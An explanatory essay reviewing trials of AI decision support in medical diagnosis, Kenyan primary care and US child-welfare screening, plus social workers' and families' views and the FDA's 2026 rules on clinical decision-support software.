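Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested doctors working with a customised GPT-4 on the original six diagnostic cases. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's assessment first, and the others gave their own answers before seeing it. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, and neither scored significantly differently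 from the model alone.

The ten-point gain is better supported than the seven-point gain. It comes from comparing randomised groups, with doctors who saw the model's advice first measured against the initial, unaided answers of doctors who saw it second. The seven-point gain compares the second group's answers before and after they saw the advice, so some of it might have come from looking at the case again. Doctors who saw the advice first also did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, by 8.9 points. This is evidence against making doctors decide before they see advice, at least when the advice is usually good.

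The model's advice also made some answers worse. Among the doctors who answered before seeing the model's view, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

### When the advice is wrong

A fourth trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested whether trained doctors would be misled by AI errors even when they could choose whether to consult the model. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, covers 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. One group got error-free suggestions, while some of the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The second group had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores, according to NEJM Clinician,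 so the course had not made the doctors immune to automation bias.

Both groups had access to AI, so the difference between them combines the loss of correct advice with the harm from flawed advice. Suppose doctors score 75% unaided, 85% with correct advice and 70% with flawed advice. The 15-point gap between the groups would then include 10 points of lost help and 5 points of harm. The trial would have needed a group without AI to measure the harm separately. But only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average effect.

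### A safety net in Nairobi

Written cases leave out most of a clinic's work. The largest tests in live care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes at several points in a visit. A green mark means the tool found no concern, and a yellow mark means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. A red mark means she must acknowledge a warning before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

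*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the AI tool. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved AI then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half, which left a lot of room for improvement.

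OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits bias, but independent confirmation was still needed.

The tool's success also depended on pressure from management. The software checked the notes of clinicians without access to the tool, but did not show them its warnings. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in only a slightly smaller share of visits than those without it, so seeing the warnings had made little difference. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how she ranked against her peers in resolving red warnings. This raised use of the tool, but a clinician whose manager counts unresolved warnings also has a reason to accept a bad one. Measuring clinicians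 this way makes a tool more prescriptive, even though they can still reject its warnings.

### Fewer errors, but healthier patients?

Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on how patients felt. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

A larger trial of the tool's effect on patients' health followed at 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. According to the University of Birmingham, the Gates Foundation funded the trial. The authors include three Penda employees but nobody from OpenAI. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool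 and 2.0% of the others.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the effect because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the comparison group. The safest reading is that the tool did not cause a large change in either direction.

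A modest benefit would have been very hard to detect because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or fever recover regardless of what the officer decides. If the tool cut treatment failures from 20 to 18 per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, at mostly the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

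Another possible explanation is that the tool improved notes more than care. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. But correct use of antibiotics, incorrect use of malaria drugs and treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. If an officer examines a child's ears but forgets to record it, she looks careless to someone who reads only the notes. A warning that reminds her to record the examination would improve her rating without changing the child's care.

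Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the patients themselves. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), on-site physicians at two Nigerian clinics saw and treated the same patients as the health workers. The physicians then judged care plans made before and after feedback from a language model, without knowing which were which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

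### Why two opinions can be worse than one

People often cannot tell when advice is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The two separate scores would fit a set of 100 reviews in which both are right on 45, only the AI is right on 28, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 17. The person's contribution then depends on the 38 reviews where they disagree. If she picks the right answer in 24 of them, the joint score is 69%. To beat the AI, she would have to pick correctly in more than 28, or about 74%, which is difficult for somebody who does little better than guessing on her own.

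In the same experiment, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why joint decisions did well where people outperformed the AI.

Doctors can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are even before she looks at an X-ray. A shadow on the image raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. The software also gives odds of 4 to 1. If its estimate were based on independent evidence, she should multiply the two to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it is based on the same shadow, it adds no new information and the probability is still 80%.

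In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two.

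Clinicians can lose the benefit of advice by giving it too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a collapsed lung at 1 to 3 (25%), and the software has new evidence that should multiply those odds by nine. The correct odds are then 3 to 1 (75%). If she only partly trusts the software and multiplies by three, she ends up at even odds (50%) and may not act.

Clinicians discount advice in other settings too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after seeing the AI's diagnosis in only 35% to 47% of cases. The AI may have been wrong in some of the other cases, but the paper also cites inertia as a cause. In Nairobi, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly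 and 232 not at all. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Even a doctor who weighs advice sensibly gains little from it if she and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose both estimate a patient's risk, with typical errors of 10 points for the doctor and 6 for the system, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. A weighted average can beat the system only if

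ρ < 6/10

The midpoint of the two estimates has a typical error of 5.8 if the errors are unrelated and 7.2 if ρ is 0.6. The second figure is better than the doctor's 10 but worse than the system's 6, as in the pooled experiments. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how errors must be related and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on several forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

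A language model can also repeat a doctor's mistakes after seeing her answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the model went first, and in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. A doctor who reads such a list may mistake it for independent confirmation of her view when the model has partly repeated that view.

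### Does practice with AI weaken doctors' skills?

Working with AI may change how well doctors perform without it, but these comparisons treat that ability as fixed. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

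The six-point drop is worrying because doctors who depend on highlighting may search less carefully without it and be less able to notice what it misses. But the study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors, so the patients may have differed, or doctors may have been busier in the later period. The result is a good reason to measure unaided skill regularly, but weaker evidence that the software caused the drop.

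Clinicians might also learn from working with AI. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the clinician's initial notes triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid problems before the tool flagged them, although some may have learned only what to write in the notes to avoid a warning. AI Consult comments on work the clinician has already done, whereas the colonoscopy software shows the doctor where to look. That difference could affect what clinicians learn, but nobody has tested the two designs against each other.

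### Should the stronger party decide alone?

If an AI system outperforms doctors and doctors make its decisions worse, patients might be better off if it decided alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the evidence for this view, arguing that where a decision can be checked and AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly reduced accuracy unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in combining information, each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to both.

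This argument is serious because an unnecessary human check can lead to deaths, just as a missing one can. But the diagnostic trials do not establish that language models outperform clinicians in practice. Goh and colleagues chose six cases from a set of 105, avoiding very simple cases and extremely rare conditions. The model's score came from three attempts at each case. A 16-point difference on six cases is weak evidence of how the model would perform across the hundreds of conditions a family doctor sees, or with the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong.

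A written case also includes the work of a clinician who questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to record. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound when she listened to an infant's heart through her stethoscope. AI Consult could not have listened to the heart, but she credits the software with helping her catch a possible defect that she would otherwise have missed. Without it, she might have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

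Defenders of autonomy can reply that AI systems are taking over more of this work. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, acknowledges that Google's AMIE has outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic conversations. In a 2026 study in *Science*, a language model outperformed physicians on several clinical reasoning tasks. Peter Brodeur, one of the researchers, told Digital Health Insights that the team was "in no way" claiming that AI was ready to replace physicians, and the team called for trials with patients. The objection about written cases will weaken if such trials go well.

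The party that is more accurate overall may still be less accurate in some cases. Suppose a system is right in 92% of 900 ordinary cases and 50% of 100 unusual ones, while doctors are right in 80% of the ordinary cases and 75% of the unusual ones. The system alone would make 878 correct decisions and doctors alone 795. If the system decided the ordinary cases and doctors the unusual ones, 903 decisions would be correct. Neither would have to judge the other's advice, but somebody would need a reliable way to identify unusual cases in advance. A similar division of labour did well in the pooled experiments, and it is a better goal than asking a doctor to approve every decision.

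Responsibility is a separate objection to letting AI decide alone. A harmed patient can ask a doctor to explain her decision, and her profession can discipline her. Software cannot be held to account in this way, so a hospital or manufacturer would have to accept responsibility first. This does not justify keeping a doctor in the process merely to sign. If she has no time to examine the case and seldom changes the outcome, she takes the blame for decisions she does not really make.

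The case for letting a system decide alone is therefore strongest for narrow tasks, such as clearing normal X-rays, where researchers can test the system on ordinary patients and later learn the right answer. Child protection agencies seldom learn whether a family they did not visit needed a visit, so researchers would struggle even to find out whether the system or the social worker decides better.

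## What happens when social workers decide with a risk score?

Hospital records partly avoid this problem, because a hospital treats an injured child whether or not child protection has visited the family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) used such records to test a risk score in a large Colorado county. When social workers could see the score, the reported children later had fewer hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment. Yet the workers did not investigate more families, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

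### A morning meeting in Colorado

On weekday mornings, three or four teams of about five social workers review the county's new referrals. For each one, they look up the family's history, read the allegation aloud and discuss it. They must all agree on whether to send an investigator, and they send one for about 30% of referrals. Many of the families who aren't investigated never learn that anyone reported them.

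In the trial, a team could also open a program that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being removed from home within two years. Removal is only a proxy for maltreatment. A chart on the screen converted the scores to probabilities (under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20), but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. The model relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection, which the workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation, so a child with a long history could score high even if the latest caller had described nothing that counts as abuse.

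The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. The program randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and kept it in the same group if it was reported again. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The results compare all the children in each group, so they measure the effect of offering the score, whether or not teams used it.

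| Hospital visits after the referral | Score hidden | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (all six kinds of visit combined) | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per 100 children | 7.9 | −3.4 (44% fewer) | 0.063 |
| Urgent admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (13% fewer) | 0.112 |
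| Visits with confirmed maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (16% fewer) | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but only the drop in the combined index was statistically significant. The index puts the six on a common scale, so that rare events such as confirmed maltreatment count as much as common ones. The researchers had registered the six outcomes before the analysis but not this way of combining them. The result depends somewhat on the weighting, because when they instead counted the hospital visits that fell into any of the categories, the drop was 13% and not significant (p = 0.100).

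The estimate has also shrunk. An earlier version of the paper, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), put the fall in child injuries at 29%. The main text of the 2026 version does not explain the smaller figure, but it corrects two errors in earlier drafts. A software problem had made the narrowing of disparities between groups look highly significant. Earlier drafts had also included 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, which made workers seem to turn away from high-scoring children.

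Two checks support the main result. Families' overall hospital visits did not fall significantly, so the drop is unlikely to mean that parents had begun to avoid doctors. The program was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to see the scores of 11% of the children in the score group. Those children fared about as well as the children whose scores the program hid on purpose.

### The same number of visits, better chosen

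With or without the score, teams investigated about the same share of families and were about as likely to investigate a child who scored 3 as one who scored 18. The score could still have helped teams that did not follow it, because they could have chosen different children to investigate when they had it.

Suppose that 100 children have similar risk scores, 20 of them are in danger, and a team can investigate 30. If the team chose at random, it would typically visit six of the 20 in danger. If the score saved the team time on family history, and the team used that time to read the allegations more carefully, it might visit ten. In both cases it would make 30 visits, and the average score of the children it visited would be the same.

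The trial gives some evidence that this happened. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those in the score group suffered less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, though the difference fell just short of significance. The trial's two groups had started with the same risks, and no investigator had visited these children, so the difference suggests that the teams left fewer endangered children uninvestigated. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the other group. They did not normally know the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder in the score group.

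Grimon and Mills think that the score drew the teams' attention to information that the score itself didn't include. A worker who saw a high score knew that the family had a long history and could ask what had changed since the last report. When teams could see the score, their notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The benefits appeared almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

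These changes in wording are small, and the researchers chose which words to count. A team that wrote "prior" in its notes did not necessarily weigh the family's history any better. The researchers also accept that seeing a number, whatever its value, might have reminded teams to consider the family's past. A trial could test this by showing some teams a one-line notice that a history exists.

The workers may also have considered how much a visit would help, apart from how high the risk was. In the previous year, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score, and one more visit might have added little. This explanation fits the results, but Grimon and Mills infer it from which children the teams picked. State rules also explain part of the pattern. They require a visit for some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history,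 and forbid one if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

### Could the score have decided alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers using the score do better than either workers or the score alone. The trial supports only the comparison with workers alone, because its two groups were workers who had the score and workers who did not. The law ruled out a third group in which the score made the decision, so the researchers simulated one.

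The researchers took the children in the group without scores and simulated a rule under which the county investigated the top 30% by score. When the rule and the workers made the same decision about a child, the researchers used the real outcome. When only the workers had investigated, the researchers assumed that dropping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the rule. When only the rule would have investigated, nobody knows what a visit would have achieved, so the researchers tried a range of guesses.

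Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was not significant. The rule was also a weak comparison because it did not account for what the caller had just alleged. A model that did might perform better, and the simulation cannot show whether workers would still improve on it.

A second comparison is relevant to policies like Allegheny County's, where the form defaults to an investigation at high scores. Some children scored 20 but the Colorado teams did not investigate them. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams that saw the score had apparently picked out most of the endangered children among those who scored 20, so compulsory visits to the rest would have found few more.

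The findings on inequality are less certain. When the scores were hidden, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller when teams could see the scores, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Without scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with scores the gap almost disappeared. But Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. In the simulation, using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' decisions did.

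The researchers worked closely with the tool's developers, though they did not build it themselves. Rhema Vaithianathan's centre developed the tool and supplied the scores and random assignments, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Pre-registration and outside funding from Princeton reduce the risk of an analysis biased in the tool's favour. Replication by a team with no ties to the developers would reduce it further.

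### Other counties, other results

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. They randomised teams each day, so a family reported twice could have its score hidden the first time and shown the second, which makes it hard to follow the effect on a child over time. Grimon and Mills report that the tool slightly shortened discussions and changed some decisions about whom to investigate, but that the trial could not detect effects on children because of its design and the pandemic.

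Video recordings from the same county suggest why the effect was small. Wildeman and his co-authors transcribed 41 meetings about 207 referrals, some of which had scores. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral and looked at the score after they had reached an initial view. They moved on if the score matched that view, and otherwise usually attributed the difference to information the model could not have, such as a parent having stopped drinking two weeks earlier. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team was about to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered.

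Across all the referrals, Wildeman and his co-authors found no association between the score and the decision. Grimon and Mills also found hardly any in their trial, yet children seemed to benefit, so the lack of an association is weak evidence that a score is useless. When the team sees the score may matter more. In the larger trial, the team heard the allegation, saw the score and then deliberated. In Douglas County, the team had nearly finished deliberating when the score appeared, so it could hardly have changed the discussion, though nobody has randomised the timing to check.

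Effects can also wear off. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 and measured how much morning decisions changed beyond any change in the afternoon:

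effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

If the share of referrals that teams investigated fell from 40% to 36% in the morning and from 41% to 40% in the afternoon, the estimated effect would be −4 − (−1), or −3 percentage points. In the real data, access to the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate low-risk referrals and more likely to choose a gentler form of assessment for the families they contacted. It made no difference to higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time. The method assumes that morning and afternoon decisions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate would be biased if, for instance, the county began sending harder cases to the morning teams.

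*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which supervisors did act on the score. The trial randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score with the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Their decisions about other children changed little. The county later received fewer reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

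Fewer reports are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than fewer injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with her parents, so a neighbour or teacher has less to report about them even if the placement makes her miserable. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports in their own trial and warn that such counts are a noisy measure of how children are doing. The Northampton score also led to more removals, which makes its mistakes more serious than those of a score that only rearranges visits.

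### When the score was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a period when a technical fault in Allegheny County miscalculated some of the inputs to its risk score, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence that automation bias is not inevitable. The workers had heard the call and could read the records, so they could notice a score that did not fit, such as a 19 for a family with one minor report five years ago. But this check would not catch errors in the records, like a string of false reports, because the score would match the file.

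The protection may also weaken as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined a child abuse hotline and found that newer workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. This does not show whether newer workers were right to rely on the scores or lacked the experience to recognise bad ones. Many child welfare workers soon leave, so an agency could eventually have no one who has made these decisions without the tool.

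### Did workers make the scores fairer?

A better-known study of Allegheny County, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022), compared workers' actual decisions with those the score alone would have produced. It concluded that workers had reduced a racial imbalance in the score. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 20 percentage points under the score alone and nine under the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole case and adjusted for the tool's limits.

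The nine-point gap is the county's actual gap, but the 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county has never let the score decide alone. The size of the hypothetical gap depends on the rule that turns a score into a decision. Suppose that 50% of Black children and 30% of white children score 11 or more, while 20% and 12% score 18 or more. Investigating everyone who scores 11 or more would produce a gap of 20 points, and investigating only those who score 18 or more would produce a gap of eight. A smaller gap is not always fairer. To know whether it is, researchers would need to know how many children in each group were in danger.

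Haim and Vaithianathan cite an evaluation, which Vaithianathan co-wrote, that found smaller gaps between Black and white children in investigations, opened cases and removals after the county introduced the tool. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, since workers who see a score might produce a smaller gap than either workers without one or the score alone. The finding counts against critics' expectation that the tool would widen the county's disparities, though other things in the county may have changed at the same time.

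Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Parker and colleagues (2022) found that scores led some counties in one state to investigate more poor families, while disparities shrank in other counties. A comparison of 121 counties found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families. Agencies in both studies used the scores after they had decided to investigate, so the results may not apply to hotline decisions. Together with the imprecise Colorado estimates, these findings do not support a general claim that scores widen racial gaps, but they leave a real concern about poor families.

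### Conditions for a useful score

The Colorado teams knew what the caller had just reported, and they knew that the model lacked this important information. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments suggest that people gain most from a system when they bring expertise of their own. Grimon and Mills propose that an agency might deliberately keep some information out of a model so that workers continue to look for it themselves. The drawback is that the score could be much less accurate without it. A trial could compare a score that omits the information with one that includes it.

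The teams also discussed each case. A worker who misread the score would have had to persuade about four colleagues, while a call screener working alone has no one to correct her. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams improved more on some measures of fairness, but they could not detect a difference in harm. The county did not assign team sizes at random, and no team consisted of one person, so the trial cannot show what the discussion contributed.

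Scores also need support after launch. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers doing extra "repair work" under time pressure to restore procedures that algorithmic tools had disrupted. It also describes a simple tool that led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. Two other cases also suggest that tools need continuing support. The effects in the western county faded, and Penda Health needed coaches before its clinicians in Nairobi acted on warnings. An agency that budgets only for the software may see little benefit after the first months.

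The score's purpose also mattered. In Colorado, it helped teams decide which families to visit when they could not visit them all. It did not indicate which service to offer or whether to remove a child. The success in Colorado is a reason to try a score for sorting referrals in a similar county, but a much weaker reason to use one later in a case.

### What social workers say

Workers' complaints about a tool often identify real faults, although workers can also dislike a tool that improves their decisions, just as people in earlier experiments disliked the most effective designs. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed 12 of Allegheny County's call screeners and supervisors ten ideas for changing the tool. The workers favoured designs that would help them understand the score, add what they knew about a family's circumstances and send corrections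 back. Many felt they had received little training in how the model worked.

Some designs that researchers expected to help made workers uncomfortable. One showed what had happened in similar past cases, and another warned that a case was unusual and the prediction therefore less certain. Both are common ways to make a model's reasoning visible, but workers objected to judging a family by what had happened to other families. Every statistical score works this way, so a clearer display will not satisfy someone who holds that objection.

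British social workers were even more hostile. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people in early 2023, including frontline workers, policy staff and academics. All opposed algorithmic systems that inform decisions about people. They had also had bad experiences with earlier technology, which they felt managers had oversold. One said frontline staff had "been sold technology as a solution" before and it hadn't worked. They were interested in AI that could reduce paperwork, if practitioners helped design it.

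Thirteen people are too few to represent the country's social workers, and the British Association of Social Workers recruited them partly through personal contacts. Four of the five frontline workers had seen little AI in their jobs, so they mostly opposed the idea rather than a tool they had tried. Their opposition still matters to an agency that wants to introduce one. The Colorado teams consulted the score even though they did not have to, but a voluntary tool will have no effect in an office where everybody refuses to use it.

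### What families say

Families who have been investigated have more at stake than social workers but less say. For *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people, including affected parents and child welfare workers. Participants worried that risk models would preserve or worsen the existing system's problems. They suggested using data to help families, and also proposed changes that needed little or no technology.

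Some critics reject the premise that child welfare agencies protect children. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the Allegheny tool, uses the term "family regulation system" alongside "child welfare", reflecting the argument that the system often punishes poor families and families of colour when they need support. A more accurate score would not reassure someone who holds this view, since it could make the agency better at something she thinks it should not do. Parents with less sweeping objections may care more about openness. In workshops with families and service providers, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that discomfort with algorithms came largely from distrust of the agency, and that clearer communication might reduce it.

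The trials leave out much of what parents fear. Grimon and Mills's harm index includes a child's broken arm but not the distress of a family whose investigation finds nothing. If two policies led to equally few injuries but one needed half as many visits, their index scores would be the same. In Colorado, the number of visits stayed constant, so the gain in safety at least did not require more intrusion. Researchers could ask parents about the experience, as they ask patients in medical trials.

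One person Wassall and colleagues interviewed was evaluating a different kind of tool, a shared online space where a child protection worker and a family can both work on the case. The tool makes no predictions, but it lets parents see what the agency has written about them, while most families can't see their risk scores.

### Language models in social work

Language models can use information that tick-box records leave out, including the allegation itself. In a study at Cardiff University, ChatGPT forecast what would happen after a referral better than the average social worker in 11 of 12 cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. The count also doesn't show how much better the forecasts were. If a model's errors were one percentage point smaller on 11 referrals and ten points larger on the twelfth, its average error would be smaller by less than a tenth of a point.

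A dozen written referrals are also weak evidence about a busy hotline, where someone has to question the caller before there is a referral to read. The study did not estimate whether a visit would help the child, but it gives agencies a reason to run a larger test, ideally with newer models and a third group of social workers who can see the model's forecasts.

Most social workers are more likely to meet a language model as a note-taker. The people Wassall and colleagues interviewed would welcome such help, and workers could spend the time saved on typing with families. A summary can do harm even if it recommends nothing, because it determines what the next reader knows. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the case notes of 617 older people who used adult social care, made copies with the person's gender swapped, and had language models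 summarise both versions. Google's Gemma emphasised health problems more in the summaries about men, and more often described men with words such as "disabled" or "complex". Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

Both models read the same notes, so an agency could introduce or avoid this bias through its choice of software alone. A council manager who read only Gemma's summaries might offer a woman less care than a man with identical needs, and would see nothing wrong in the summaries. Newer models may behave differently, but the swapping test needs few resources, and a council could repeat it on its own records whenever its supplier changes the model.

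A drafting tool can also make errors harder for workers to catch. Allegheny's screeners could spot a miscalculated score because they had heard the call, and the Colorado teams improved on the score because they could see the allegation. If software writes the account of the call, the history and the draft assessment, a reader who was not there has no separate source to check them against. A worker who was there can correct the draft if she reads it soon after the conversation and has enough time. Agencies could measure how often workers correct drafts by planting a few known errors in them during training.

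## When does the law treat advice as a decision?

A worker who cannot check a draft or a score has to trust it, and some laws on decision support depend on how much she relies on it. In the United States, medical software can be exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, a score can count as a decision in itself if the people who receive it rely on it heavily.

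### The American rule on options

A medical device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart trace.
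2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Most of the argument has been about the third criterion. In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA took it to mean that an exempt tool should offer a list of options rather than one specific answer. Ropes & Gray's *Is your clinical decision support software a medical device* (2022) explains that a score for the risk of a particular disease also failed the criterion. The agency took this view because it thought automation bias was more likely when software gives a single answer.

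The FDA replaced this guidance in January 2026. Lists still meet the third criterion, whether or not the software ranks them. The FDA now also does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the tool meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not changed its interpretation of the statute. The tool is still a device under that interpretation, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again.

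| Software | FDA's approach in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks treatments for glaucoma | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis | Offers options |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | No enforcement | Only one appropriate option |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | No enforcement | Treated like a single recommendation |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Regulated | Urgent |
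| Warns of sepsis | Regulated | Specific and urgent |
| Ranks possible diagnoses from a scan | Regulated | Analyses an image |
| Ranks depression treatments without the full studies behind the ranking | Regulated | Doctor cannot review the basis |

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and its examples make the phrase harder to understand. One example is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account. If preferences can change the plan, more than one plan must be appropriate. Another is the heart risk score, which is not an option. A developer can therefore do little more than compare its product with the examples.

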